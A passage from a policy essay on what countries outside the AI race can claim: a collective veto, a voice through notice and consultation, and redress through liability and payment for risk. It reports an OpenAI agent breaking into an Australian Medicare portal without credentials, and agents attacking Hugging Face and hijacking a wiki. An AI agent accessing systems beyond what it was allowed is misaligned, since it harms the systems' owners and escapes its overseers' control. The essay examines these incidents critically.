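A collective veto would deal with most of the hold-outs. The rule might forbid development if a third of the world's countries objected, or if the objecting countries had a third of its people. That would take 65 countries or about 2.7 billion people, so neither North Korea nor India could block development alone. If one country asked for too much, the racing states could seek support from others.

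The drawback is that Chad could lose the vote. That happened to the Marshallese, whose petition went to a council where few members had reason to fear fallout. The danger would be smaller with AI, because extinction threatens every country and people everywhere could share the herder's objection. A racing state could still try to win votes by offering aid, cheap computing power or military protection.

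The veto could also apply only above a certain level of capability, which would leave ordinary products alone and keep many of the benefits. The 2025 public statement, for example, would prohibit only superintelligence. But developers may not know that a system is superintelligent until they have built it, so the limit would have to be lower and based on something inspectors can measure in advance. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on the computing power used to train a model, but points out that AI would keep improving under the cap through better data and algorithms. A fixed cap would therefore allow more and more dangerous systems. Similarly, the International Law Commission declined to list hazardous activities because changing technology would quickly make any list out of date.

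Outsiders might most easily get a veto over decisions about when to change the limit. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty without rules for ending it generally ends only if all the parties consent. If Chad joined such a treaty, the racing states could not lawfully abolish the limit without Chad's consent. Finke doubts that they would accept this, because they would give up too much sovereignty. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for further development, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. He suggests four months' notice, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. The other parties' veto could then delay a withdrawing state by only four months.

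### Who could actually stop the race?

Some countries might be able to block the race even without a legal right to. As Katzke and Futerman note, only a well-resourced state with AI companies, data centres and chip factories could build superintelligence first, and the racing states depend on other countries for some of these resources. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. South Korea supplies much of the specialised memory they need, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals. These countries could refuse to sell without overturning the Lake Lanoux award, because they would only be making decisions about their own exports, though they might face a trade dispute.

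The European Union can also set conditions for selling AI to its roughly 450 million people. This gives it useful leverage over a company that needs revenue, but less over a government that thinks the future of the world is at stake. These conditions also regulate the sale of models better than their training.

So far, suppliers have mostly used their leverage to help one racing state against the other. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, largely because of American pressure. Using this leverage against the United States would be much harder. ASML's machines contain American parts, including a light source made in San Diego, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence. The suppliers also earn a great deal from the race. An embargo would take time to work, since the racing states could keep using the chips they already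 had.

An embargo that slowed only the leader might increase the risk of disaster. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, cutting the lead from 0.3 to 0.1, with enmity at 0.5, would lower the leader's safety level from 0.6 to 0.2 and double the chance of disaster to 80 percent. A coalition would therefore have to put pressure on both racing states at once. Taiwan's factories are one way to do this, because much of China's AI also runs on American-designed chips made there.

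*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori et al., 2025) proposes a coalition that would try to deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. Its members would use trade restrictions, which would put on more pressure as more countries joined. This is a sensible response to the weakness of any one middle power. The early stage would be the hardest, when the coalition is still small and the United States and China can punish or reward its members one at a time. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would matter far more then than fifty countries with no part in the chip supply chain.

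Leverage might instead get a few countries a say in an agreement run by the racing states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a governing council with the United States and China as its first members. Other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development might join later, but the council is meant to stay small so that it can act quickly. That would keep Buchanan and Tullock's decision costs low, to the detriment of countries left off the council. Another idea, which Finke mentions but does not rely on, is for the signatories to hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Each would then have a full veto, since it could halt development by withholding its key. But the signatories in the agreement he considers are China and the members of NATO, so Spain would hold a key while most countries, including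 Chad, would not.

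## The claim to a voice

The Dutch government can get a hearing in Washington because the racing states need ASML's machines. Chad sells nothing that the race depends on, so to get a voice, it has to show that the racing states owe it one. The Lake Lanoux award, which denied Spain a veto but required France to consult it, is a useful precedent.

### Who counts as affected?

The usual argument for a voice is the principle of affected interests, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in making it. The philosopher Robert Goodin defends a version of it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). A people cannot begin by voting on who belongs to it, because someone would first have to decide who could vote. Most countries let history and territory determine who belongs. Goodin thinks this works only because neighbours' decisions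 usually affect one another, so the underlying reason to include someone is that a decision affects her.

Deciding who is affected is hard, though. Suppose the town upstream votes on the factory's new solvent. The decision changes the villagers' drinking water only if the town votes yes, so nobody could know whether the villagers were entitled to vote until the votes were in. Goodin would include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. But almost any decision might affect almost anyone, so he concludes that, in principle, nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything. He knows this will not happen, and considers substitutes such as legal limits on what a state may do to outsiders and compensation when it harms them.

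Nozick thought the principle itself was wrong. If four men propose to the same woman, her choice deeply affects all of them, but none of them gets a vote. This is a good objection to the principle as it stands, but the rejected men lose nothing that was theirs, whereas the herder in Chad could lose his life. A narrower principle would give people a say in decisions that put them at serious risk of losing something they have a right to keep. That would exclude the suitors and most of the trivial cases that led Goodin to a world electorate.

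The problem of deciding who should have a say nearly disappears for extinction risk, because everyone alive is exposed. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey propose in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's influence over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. If lives were the only stakes in the race, Americans would have about 4 percent of the influence. The problem returns for smaller harms. If a model's main danger is that it helps scammers, it is hard to say which countries should be consulted.

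Some philosophers hold that only people who have to obey a decision are entitled to help make it. On this view, Chadians have no claim to vote in American elections because they don't have to obey American law. But a voice is much less than a vote, and France had to consult Spain even though Spain did not have to obey French law.

### What a legitimate institution needs

A country with a right to be heard also needs somewhere to be heard. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed standards for global bodies. They think the consent of states is not enough to make such a body legitimate, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states often have little choice but to join. They also think full global democracy is too much to ask at present.

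Their own standard requires that democratic states continue to consent to the institution. The institution must not persistently violate basic human rights, it must provide benefits that states could not get without it, and it must roughly follow its own rules and pursue its own stated goals. It must also be transparent, because outsiders cannot check any of this without information. Finally, it must be accountable to the right people and open to challenge, including challenges to its goals. An AI agency that answered only to the United States and China would not be accountable to the herder.

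Buchanan and Keohane wrote about institutions that make rules, such as the World Trade Organization, and no such institution governs the AI race. Their demands for information and accountability still apply to a racing state that only consults other countries. Together with the law on hazardous activities near borders, they suggest five tests of whether a country has a voice:

- Notice: racing states tell it about dangerous steps before taking them, and about accidents soon enough for it to protect itself.
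- Access to evidence: it can see the test results and incident reports it needs to judge the danger, and has experts who can interpret them.
- A seat: it can speak where governments discuss the decision, either directly or through someone it has chosen.
- A duty to answer: the racing state has to reply to its objections in public and give reasons.
- An effect on the decision: good objections sometimes change what the racing state does.

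States already accept most of these duties in other fields. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout first. By September governments had negotiated a convention requiring prompt notice of nuclear accidents that could send radioactive material across a border. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all joined it.

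The Espoo Convention of 1991 goes further and requires a state planning a large project, such as a refinery, to give a neighbouring state's public the same chance to comment as its own public if the project is likely to cause significant harm there. The state must then take the comments into account and send its neighbour the final decision with its reasons. Most of the convention's members are European. The United States signed but never ratified it.

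The test of effect is the easiest to misunderstand, because a country can have a real voice and still lose the argument. Spain lost the Lake Lanoux arbitration, but its objections had already improved France's plan. One decision is not enough to judge whether a state meets this test. If a racing state consulted other countries about ten new models and changed nothing, the consultations would almost certainly be a formality.

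### What governments set up

Countries outside the race have become much more vocal about AI. At the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The speakers wanted different things. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI, while South Korea's proposed a global hub to spread AI's benefits. Pakistan backed slower development of frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping."

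Pakistan's concern is reasonable. The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that Hugging Face's co-founder said his company had used a Chinese model to fight off OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. If an American company had trouble getting the tools it needed, a Pakistani hospital would probably have more trouble. Giving these countries a voice would not necessarily slow the race, since some of them would use it to ask for better access.

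#### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly created the scientific panel and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* reported. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Dialogue opened in New York in September 2025 with a day of speeches, and the Assembly scheduled further sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

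Like every UN member, Chad has a seat in the Dialogue by right. It also gets free advice from the panel, which matters to a government with few AI experts of its own. But the panel cannot make a company hand over evidence, and neither the companies nor the racing states have to reply to what it writes. Its brief on the Hugging Face attack came out about two months after the attack. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it can do little about the danger that the race will start a war. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained that a few companies were promoting a race while bypassing the UN and its panel.

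#### The Call for Control

Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. Its signatories want companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents and to give countries in every region access to scientific expertise. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain levels of capability.

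The official text published by the President of the Republic of Finland had 22 signatories at launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The other countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed.

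The Call remained open to other leaders, but how many joined is unclear. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and an October commentary in IPS Journal mentioned more than 20 besides Finland and Norway. Some governments may have joined by then, or the writers may have counted Finland twice and the Commission as a country.

The 20 original countries have about 490 million people, or 6 percent of the world's population. Counting everyone in the European Union because the Commission's president signed would raise this to about 9 percent. Kenya and South Africa were the only African signatories at launch, and none were from Latin America. The Call is not binding, and its signatories have not said what level of capability should bring governments together. They also did not ask for a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore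 joins EU and other nations in call for control* noted.

#### The Security Council meeting

On 23 September France used its month as president of the UN Security Council to hold a meeting on frontier AI. The Council had discussed AI several times since 2023, but never with a focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. Four outside speakers briefed its 15 members: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio of the scientific panel.

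Some of their proposals would help countries outside the race. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that governments accountable to their people should shape them. This is welcome, but the US government is accountable to Americans, so a decision could satisfy Altman's principle without anyone consulting the herder.

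Three African countries, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia and Somalia, had seats on the Council that year, but Chad did not. The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the meeting that developing countries could not be "reduced to the role of mere users" of technology designed elsewhere (*At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, The Straits Times).

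Under Article 31 of the UN Charter, states outside the Council may join a discussion, without a vote, when the Council considers that it specially affects their interests. This is close to Goodin's principle, except that the Council decides who is affected. At its AI debate in September 2025, the Council admitted other states that had asked to speak (United Nations, 2025). The 2026 meeting was a briefing, a format in which usually only members and invited guests speak. During the briefing, Australia's prime minister told reporters elsewhere in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and reached non-public files. Australia had one of the clearest complaints of any state but no seat at the meeting, and its public was hearing about the intrusion about three months after it happened.

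#### The Paris Declaration

The Paris Declaration of 9 November came out of a meeting that President Macron hosted for about 50 people, many of them on video. It is the only one of these initiatives that AI companies signed. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia) as signatories. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) lists only six of the states and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI, so the list may have changed around the time of publication. The US Treasury secretary took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

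The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. The developers promised mechanisms for shutting their models down, even during training. The signatories also support sharing warnings about serious incidents, but they did not commit to a new mechanism for this, agreeing only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". One passage covers redress for harm that crosses borders.

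A country outside the race could learn something useful from such a repository, but in practice the companies would decide which results are sensitive. The results that matter most to an exposed country, such as a model's ability to help make a weapon, are the most likely to stay secret. The companies also promised to meet safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For OpenAI and Anthropic that mainly means American authorities, so Sierra Leone's signature gives it no power over either company.

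The table shows how the four initiatives do on the five tests for a country such as Chad.

| Test | UN panel and Global Dialogue | Call for Control | Security Council meeting | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Only after the event | Proposed | No | Supported, mainly among signatories |
| Access to evidence | Partly, through expert summaries | Proposed for every region | Four public briefings | Promised for non-sensitive results |
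| A seat | Yes, for every UN member | 20 countries at launch, open to others | 15 Council members | Nine countries and nine companies |
| A duty to answer | No | No | No, though both racing states spoke | No |
| An effect on the decision | None visible | None visible | None visible | Shutdown mechanisms, if companies keep their word |

The initiative that includes every country cannot bind the developers, while the one that some developers signed includes very few countries. No initiative requires a racing state to answer objections. That would also be the easiest gap to close, because a government can reply to an objection without revealing a secret or delaying a model.

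Giving a government a seat in talks on AI may not give its people a voice, especially in a country like Afghanistan. One partial solution is to choose people by lottery. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change selected 100 people from around the world this way and presented the group's conclusions at that year's UN climate conference. A similar assembly on AI could include a Chadian herder, but 100 people cannot speak for eight billion, and governments could ignore them.

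### "You should do the same for your people"

The US government rejects the idea that an international body should control AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" over superintelligence, the term the administration now uses for AI. He had told the Council almost the same thing a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

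Kratsios said the American people's representatives would regulate on their behalf, and told other governments, "You should do the same for your people." MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he thought sovereign nations, responsible companies and free people, rather than a global regulator, would secure a prosperous future. He also said that nobody can govern a technology they don't understand. Russia partly agreed. Xinhua reported that its deputy ambassador said states should decide on controls nationally and any dialogue should be based on consensus. Under a consensus rule, either racing state could block any proposal it disliked.

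One serious objection to a global regulator is that nobody could vote it out, the way voters can remove a legislature that regulates badly. Many of the governments that would help run it are unelected, and some might use it to slow a rival or control what their citizens can read. Buchanan and Keohane require the continuing consent of democratic states partly for reasons like these.

But a country's own laws cannot protect it from most of the danger. Neither Chad nor the European Union can order a laboratory in California to isolate its tests, whatever rules they set for selling AI at home. Many countries would struggle to regulate AI even within their own borders. In 2025 Algeria's foreign minister said that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the rules they needed for AI.

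Kratsios's principle also supports the other side, because if each people should govern itself, Chadians should decide which risks Chadians run, and the racing states now decide for them. Australia made the same point about French fallout. A defender of the US position could say that self-government concerns what a state does at home, and that every state's choices have some effect abroad. This is true of interest rates and farm subsidies, but a risk of killing people in other countries is much harder to treat as a domestic matter.

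The objection is also to a global regulator, but countries can have a voice without one. The United States could give notice of dangerous tests, publish its reasons and answer written objections without letting anyone else decide. It has already agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents, so it accepts that another country may need to be told about them. Kratsios himself wanted international bodies to share best practices and help countries build their own expertise. If that included sharing test results, countries would have some access to the evidence. If other governments don't understand AI well enough to govern it, that is a reason to show them the evidence.

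### Does a voice without power only lend approval?

A racing state might listen to other countries, change nothing and then claim that it had consulted the world. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, an American planner who had worked on federal urban programmes, ranked forms of public involvement on eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She classed informing and consulting people as tokenism when nothing guarantees that officials will act on what they hear. All four AI initiatives are probably on those two rungs or below them.

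There is good evidence for this criticism. The IPS Journal commentary criticizes the Security Council for hearing from the same chief executives who call for a pause while rushing to build more powerful systems. Apart from the representatives of member states, Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry, and no women and nobody from civil society or the Global South spoke. Those representatives included Wagner, a woman who spoke for an African state. But the Council chose the four experts who framed the discussion, and three of them run AI companies. In Paris, companies made promises that no court or regulator can enforce. Stanciuc reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers it too weak.

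Governments can also use people's statements against them, as American officials did when they quoted the Marshallese petition in support of more nuclear tests. Similarly, a state in the AI race could cite another country's signature on a declaration welcoming responsible AI development.

Countries can state in writing that taking part in talks does not mean accepting the risk, much as several states reserved their legal rights when they joined the climate treaties. Staying away would protect them less. Chad's absence from a meeting would not slow any training run, and the racing states would hear only from each other and their allies.

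Even a weak voice can create a record of disagreement, which the Marshall Islands lacked when it sued the nuclear powers. If a procedure let Kenya send the United States a precise objection and required a reply within, say, 90 days, a refusal would be strong evidence that the two states disagreed. The procedure wouldn't give a court jurisdiction, but it would remove the obstacle that defeated the Marshall Islands. If a government has to give its reasons in public, its own voters and legislators can also check them.

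This reply works only if racing states have a duty to answer objections, so that duty matters more than a seat. Having a seat but getting no answer is close to what Arnstein called tokenism. But even with that duty, a state that believes the future depends on winning could answer every objection and continue racing.

A stronger design would take away a racing state's power to suppress criticism of itself. The IPS Journal commentary points to the body that monitors the OECD's convention against bribery. Independent experts assess each country, and the members approve the assessment by consensus minus one, so the country under review cannot block it alone. A similar body could publish assessments of American and Chinese safety measures over the objections of either government. The two together could still block a report, so the rule would have to be consensus minus two. Neither has shown any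 interest in joining such a body, but the countries that signed the Call could start without them, using whatever evidence the companies publish.

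## The claim to redress

A veto and a voice matter before a racing state acts, while redress comes afterwards. Redress can cover both harm and exposure to risk. If the factory's tank bursts and the solvent poisons the village's water, the owner owes the villagers for the harm. If the tank stands there for twenty years and never bursts, he may still owe them something for the danger. Payment for exposure is smaller than payment for harm, but it goes to everyone who was put at risk.

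### Harm and exposure

Almost every theory of risk supports payment for harm. Theories that add up gains and losses support it because companies take more care when they have to pay for damage, though the money could then go to a treasury just as well as to the victims. Ex post contractualists can support it for the victims' sake, but, as Endörfer argued, it is hard to explain on the ex ante view.

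Paying people for being exposed to a risk is more controversial than paying them for harm. One of Nozick's three rules requires payment for exposure. Oberdiek's theory also supports it, because a person loses safe options as soon as the danger begins. Maheshwari's theory supports it only if the risk causes something further, such as distress. On the domination theory, neither kind of payment is enough, because a person who is paid can still be under another's power, as a paid slave is.

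Courts rarely award damages for exposure to a risk alone. Michael Buckley, a pipefitter for a New York railway, worked in asbestos dust for about an hour a day over three years. His experts put his added risk of dying from it at between 1 and 5 percent, but he had no symptoms. In 1997 the US Supreme Court refused him damages for his distress and a lump sum for future medical check-ups. The judges worried about a flood of claims from people who would never fall ill. That concern is reasonable when someone like Buckley can sue again if he develops cancer. It is less reasonable when applied to a herder in Chad who faces an added 1 percent risk of human extinction, because he could not sue afterwards.

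### The agent in the Medicare portal

The best-documented case of a racing state's AI intruding on an outside country happened in Australia. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, the agent turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

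OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, by emailing an inbox that receives security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the message the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, so the government was responsible for nine days of the delay.

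A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), and the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began by apologising. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI's agents had reached data in at least five Australian government websites, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents.

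Kwon promised that OpenAI would in future give notice immediately, even when the facts were incomplete, and monitor models more closely during training. It would also review its agents' tests back to November 2025, set up a local taskforce and support a law requiring companies to report such incidents. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that the week before, the company had reported another intrusion, in New South Wales, within 48 hours. Press accounts of the hearing mention no offer of money.

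Lawyers would class most of this as satisfaction and guarantees of non-repetition, both recognised forms of redress. But nobody could enforce the promises, and Australia got them partly because it has an active parliament and a market that OpenAI wants to keep.

### Who was liable, and to whom?

The injured party was the Australian government, which owned the portal. Its losses were mainly staff time spent investigating and the cost of repairs. It could perhaps have sued OpenAI for these, but the damages would hardly have justified the lawsuit.

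A criminal case would have been difficult too. Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to gain unauthorised access to restricted data, and the offence can apply to someone abroad if their act has its result in Australia. But the offender must intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. An AI agent is not a legal person, and OpenAI says it did not intend the intrusion. Under Australian law, prosecutors could try to prove the company's intention by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated such conduct, but no court has applied that rule to an AI developer.

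The Australian government considered whether OpenAI's Medicare breach was illegal. It also asked, in the *Terms of Reference* for its review, whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties were sufficient. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that experts wanted the company charged, and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped because it had not technically broken the law.

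OpenAI told Australia of the breach about four weeks after its security team logged it. The delay probably broke no Australian rule on AI, because the government was still deciding whether to require such reports. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two, according to Fortune's (2026) account of another OpenAI incident, the hijacking of a German wiki. Fortune also notes that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents.

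On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. It plans a regulator that can penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly. It will also consider an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by one's own AI model, which would apply even if nobody intended the break-in. Legislation is due in 2027, probably too late to apply to the June breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, which carries a press report, says that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences and that companies that report promptly will probably get some protection from penalties. That protection seems sensible, because victims cannot claim redress for a breach they never learn about.

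Albanese called the direct effects minor but warned that a similar failure elsewhere might be more serious. Compensation for the harm done would therefore have given Australia very little, even though the incident had exposed a much larger danger.

### Does the United States answer for OpenAI?

Australia's complaints went to OpenAI, but a country might also hold the company's home state responsible. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its officials, of bodies that exercise governmental powers, and of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

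Courts apply the last of these strictly. In the 1980s the United States armed, trained and paid the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found this support unlawful, but it did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses of civilians, because there was no proof that it had effective control over the operations in which they were committed. The US government did far less to direct an agent looking up Australian medicine prices. Its power to cut off foreign users of a model shows that it could control the company, but not that it directed this act.

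When French secret agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour in 1985, killing a photographer, France was legally responsible because the agents were its officials. France and New Zealand asked the UN Secretary-General to settle the dispute, and in 1986 he ruled that France should apologise and pay New Zealand $7 million. An intrusion by a private company's software gives the victim no equivalent claim.

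Australia's other option is to argue that the United States itself failed in its duty of prevention. It would not matter then that OpenAI was private, but Australia would have to show that the American government had taken too little care. In June that government had a plausible excuse, because agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face and few people outside the companies knew how easily agents could escape. The excuse gets weaker with each incident, especially while Washington does not require companies to report them. The claim would also be difficult because the duty concerns significant harm and the draft articles on prevention cover only activities with physical consequences, while a few hours inside a statistics server involved neither.

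### Liability without fault

Both routes require the victim to prove facts about another government that may be hidden from the victim. Strict liability avoids this because whoever causes the damage pays for it, however careful they were.

The strongest claim to redress between states is under the Space Liability Convention of 1972. A state that launches a space object, pays for its launch, or allows the launch from its territory is absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground, even if the launch is private. The victim's government brings the claim through diplomats, normally within a year, and there is no limit on the amount. If the two governments cannot agree, either can demand a commission to decide, but its decision binds them only if both agreed to that beforehand.

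Canada made the first claim under the convention. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over the Northwest Territories and scattered radioactive debris across a huge area. Like Australia in 2026, Canada suffered little damage beyond the cost of finding out what had happened and cleaning up. The search cost about C$14 million, of which Canada claimed only the extra expense, about C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim, without admitting liability, although the rule was almost as favourable to Canada as it could be.

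A similar treaty for AI would make the United States liable for an agent that escaped from a test on American soil. It would suit the Medicare breach but not downloaded models, because thousands of people may run and alter a model after its release, and no single event corresponds to a launch. The space convention covers only death, injury and damage to property, so an AI treaty would also have to cover stolen data and money. The two racing states would have to join. They accepted the space rule when each was launching satellites over the other, and each might see a similar advantage in an AI treaty if it feared the other's agents enough.

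The International Law Commission took a different approach in its 2006 principles on allocating loss, which deal with hazardous activities that harm another country even though nobody broke the law. They recommend that governments make the operator pay without proof of fault and require it to carry insurance. An industry fund should cover what the operator cannot pay, and the state should ensure there is more money if the fund runs short. Foreign victims should have the same access to courts as local ones. These are good rules for an agent that escapes from a laboratory, but they are not binding, and like the articles on prevention they concern physical harm. They also define the operator as whoever controls the activity when the accident happens, so if a fraudster downloads a model and uses it to empty bank accounts in Kenya, the operator would be the fraudster.

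The right to sue in a foreign court can also help victims less than expected. After gas from a plant majority-owned by the American company Union Carbide killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, victims sued in New York, and the judge sent the case to India. The Indian government, which had made itself the victims' sole representative, asked for more than $3 billion and settled for $470 million in 1989. If an American AI company harmed people abroad, an American court could likewise send their case home, and their government could settle it for too little.

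Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks at how other industries pay for disasters that cross borders. International nuclear conventions make the reactor's operator solely liable, so victims do not have to work out which supplier was at fault. Under the Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, compensation comes in layers, with at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from its government and €300 million from the member states together. This €1.5 billion is decent cover for a moderate accident, but it would have met less than 3 percent of the compensation for the Fukushima disaster, which has already passed ¥10 trillion (more than $60 billion).

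Tran doubts that anyone can find the right party to channel AI liability to. A small company might build a medical chatbot on an American model and give patients dangerous advice. Channeling liability to the small company would bankrupt it and leave the patients with little, while channeling it to the American developer would make the developer pay for a product it never saw. This is a real problem, but mainly for products that others build on a model. OpenAI trained, owned and ran the agent that entered the Medicare portal, so it was the only sensible defendant.

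A shared fund could compensate victims when nobody can trace the model or the culprit. Tran cites the scheme that compensated people in poorer countries for Covid vaccine injuries without requiring them to prove fault. She notes the objection that a publicly financed AI fund would let companies keep the profits while taxpayers covered the losses. The funds that pay for oil spills from tankers avoid this by charging companies according to how much oil they receive by sea. An AI fund could charge developers according to the computing power they use, which would be a workable basis for a levy even though it is a poor measure of danger.

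Governments have not got that far. The Paris Declaration, in the version from the Government of the Netherlands, has one clause on redress. In it, policymakers recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for "large-scale damages" and protect the victims, "including where harm crosses borders". The stated purpose is legal certainty for AI companies. The clause does not commit anyone to act, and it would not cover an incident as small as the Medicare breach. Companies usually get legal certainty from a limit on what they can owe, and the nuclear industry got such limits in return for strict liability. That exchange can be fair if somebody else has agreed to pay for damage above the limit.

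### The price of exposure

Liability regimes compensate people only after harm has occurred. Economists calculate payments for exposure to risk using the value of a statistical life. If 1,000 people would each accept $1,000 to face an added 0.1 percent risk of death, they would receive $1 million in total and one of them would die on average, so they value a statistical life at $1 million.

Suppose the race adds a 0.1 percent risk of death, from an engineered epidemic for example, for everyone in a country of 50 million people. At $1 million a life:

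0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000 per person

$1,000 × 50,000,000 = $50 billion

The sum is large but not impossible to pay. Charging it in advance is also one way to make a racing state pay for the risk of a catastrophe that would leave nobody alive to claim compensation.

The result depends heavily on the $1 million. Economists often start with an American figure and adjust it for income:

value in Chad = value in the United States × (Chadian income ÷ American income)^e

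Here e is the rate at which people's willingness to pay for safety rises with income. Average income is roughly 80 times higher in the United States than in Chad. If an American life is valued at $10 million and e is 1, a Chadian life is valued at $125,000. For the same 0.1 percent risk, an American would get $10,000 and the herder $125. If e is 1.5, which some economists think is more realistic for poor countries, the herder would get about $14.

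One defence of the method is that it reflects people's own choices. A poor man may prefer $200 for his children's schooling to a tiny improvement in his safety, and a poor country's government that spent as much on road barriers as the Americans do would have nothing left for clinics. That is a good reason for Chad to use a low figure when it spends its own money, but not for the United States to use it when deciding how much danger to impose on Chad, because the low figure then benefits the country that creates the risk. In 1995 a chapter of the UN climate panel's report drew on estimates that valued a life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $100,000 in the poorest. Developing countries protested, and the summary that governments approved recorded no consensus on how to value lives across countries.

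A single world price for a life is better. At $1 million a life, the herder would get $1,000, probably about a year's income for him. An American exposed to the same risk would get the same $1,000, a few days' pay. The American might well think this too little, but the racing states would no longer save money by endangering poor people.

Nobody can show that the added risk is 0.1 percent rather than 0.01 percent, and the payment owed would differ tenfold between the two. If a country accepts payment for exposure and its people then suffer the harm, the racing state could also argue that it has already paid. Treating the payment as an insurance premium might solve this second problem. If deaths occurred separately, like road deaths, $50 billion would provide $1 million for the family of each of the 50,000 people expected to die. But if the danger was a 1 in 1,000 chance of everyone dying,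 the insurer would need $50 trillion to pay the same amount per death, and no families would be left to receive it.

### Sharing the winnings

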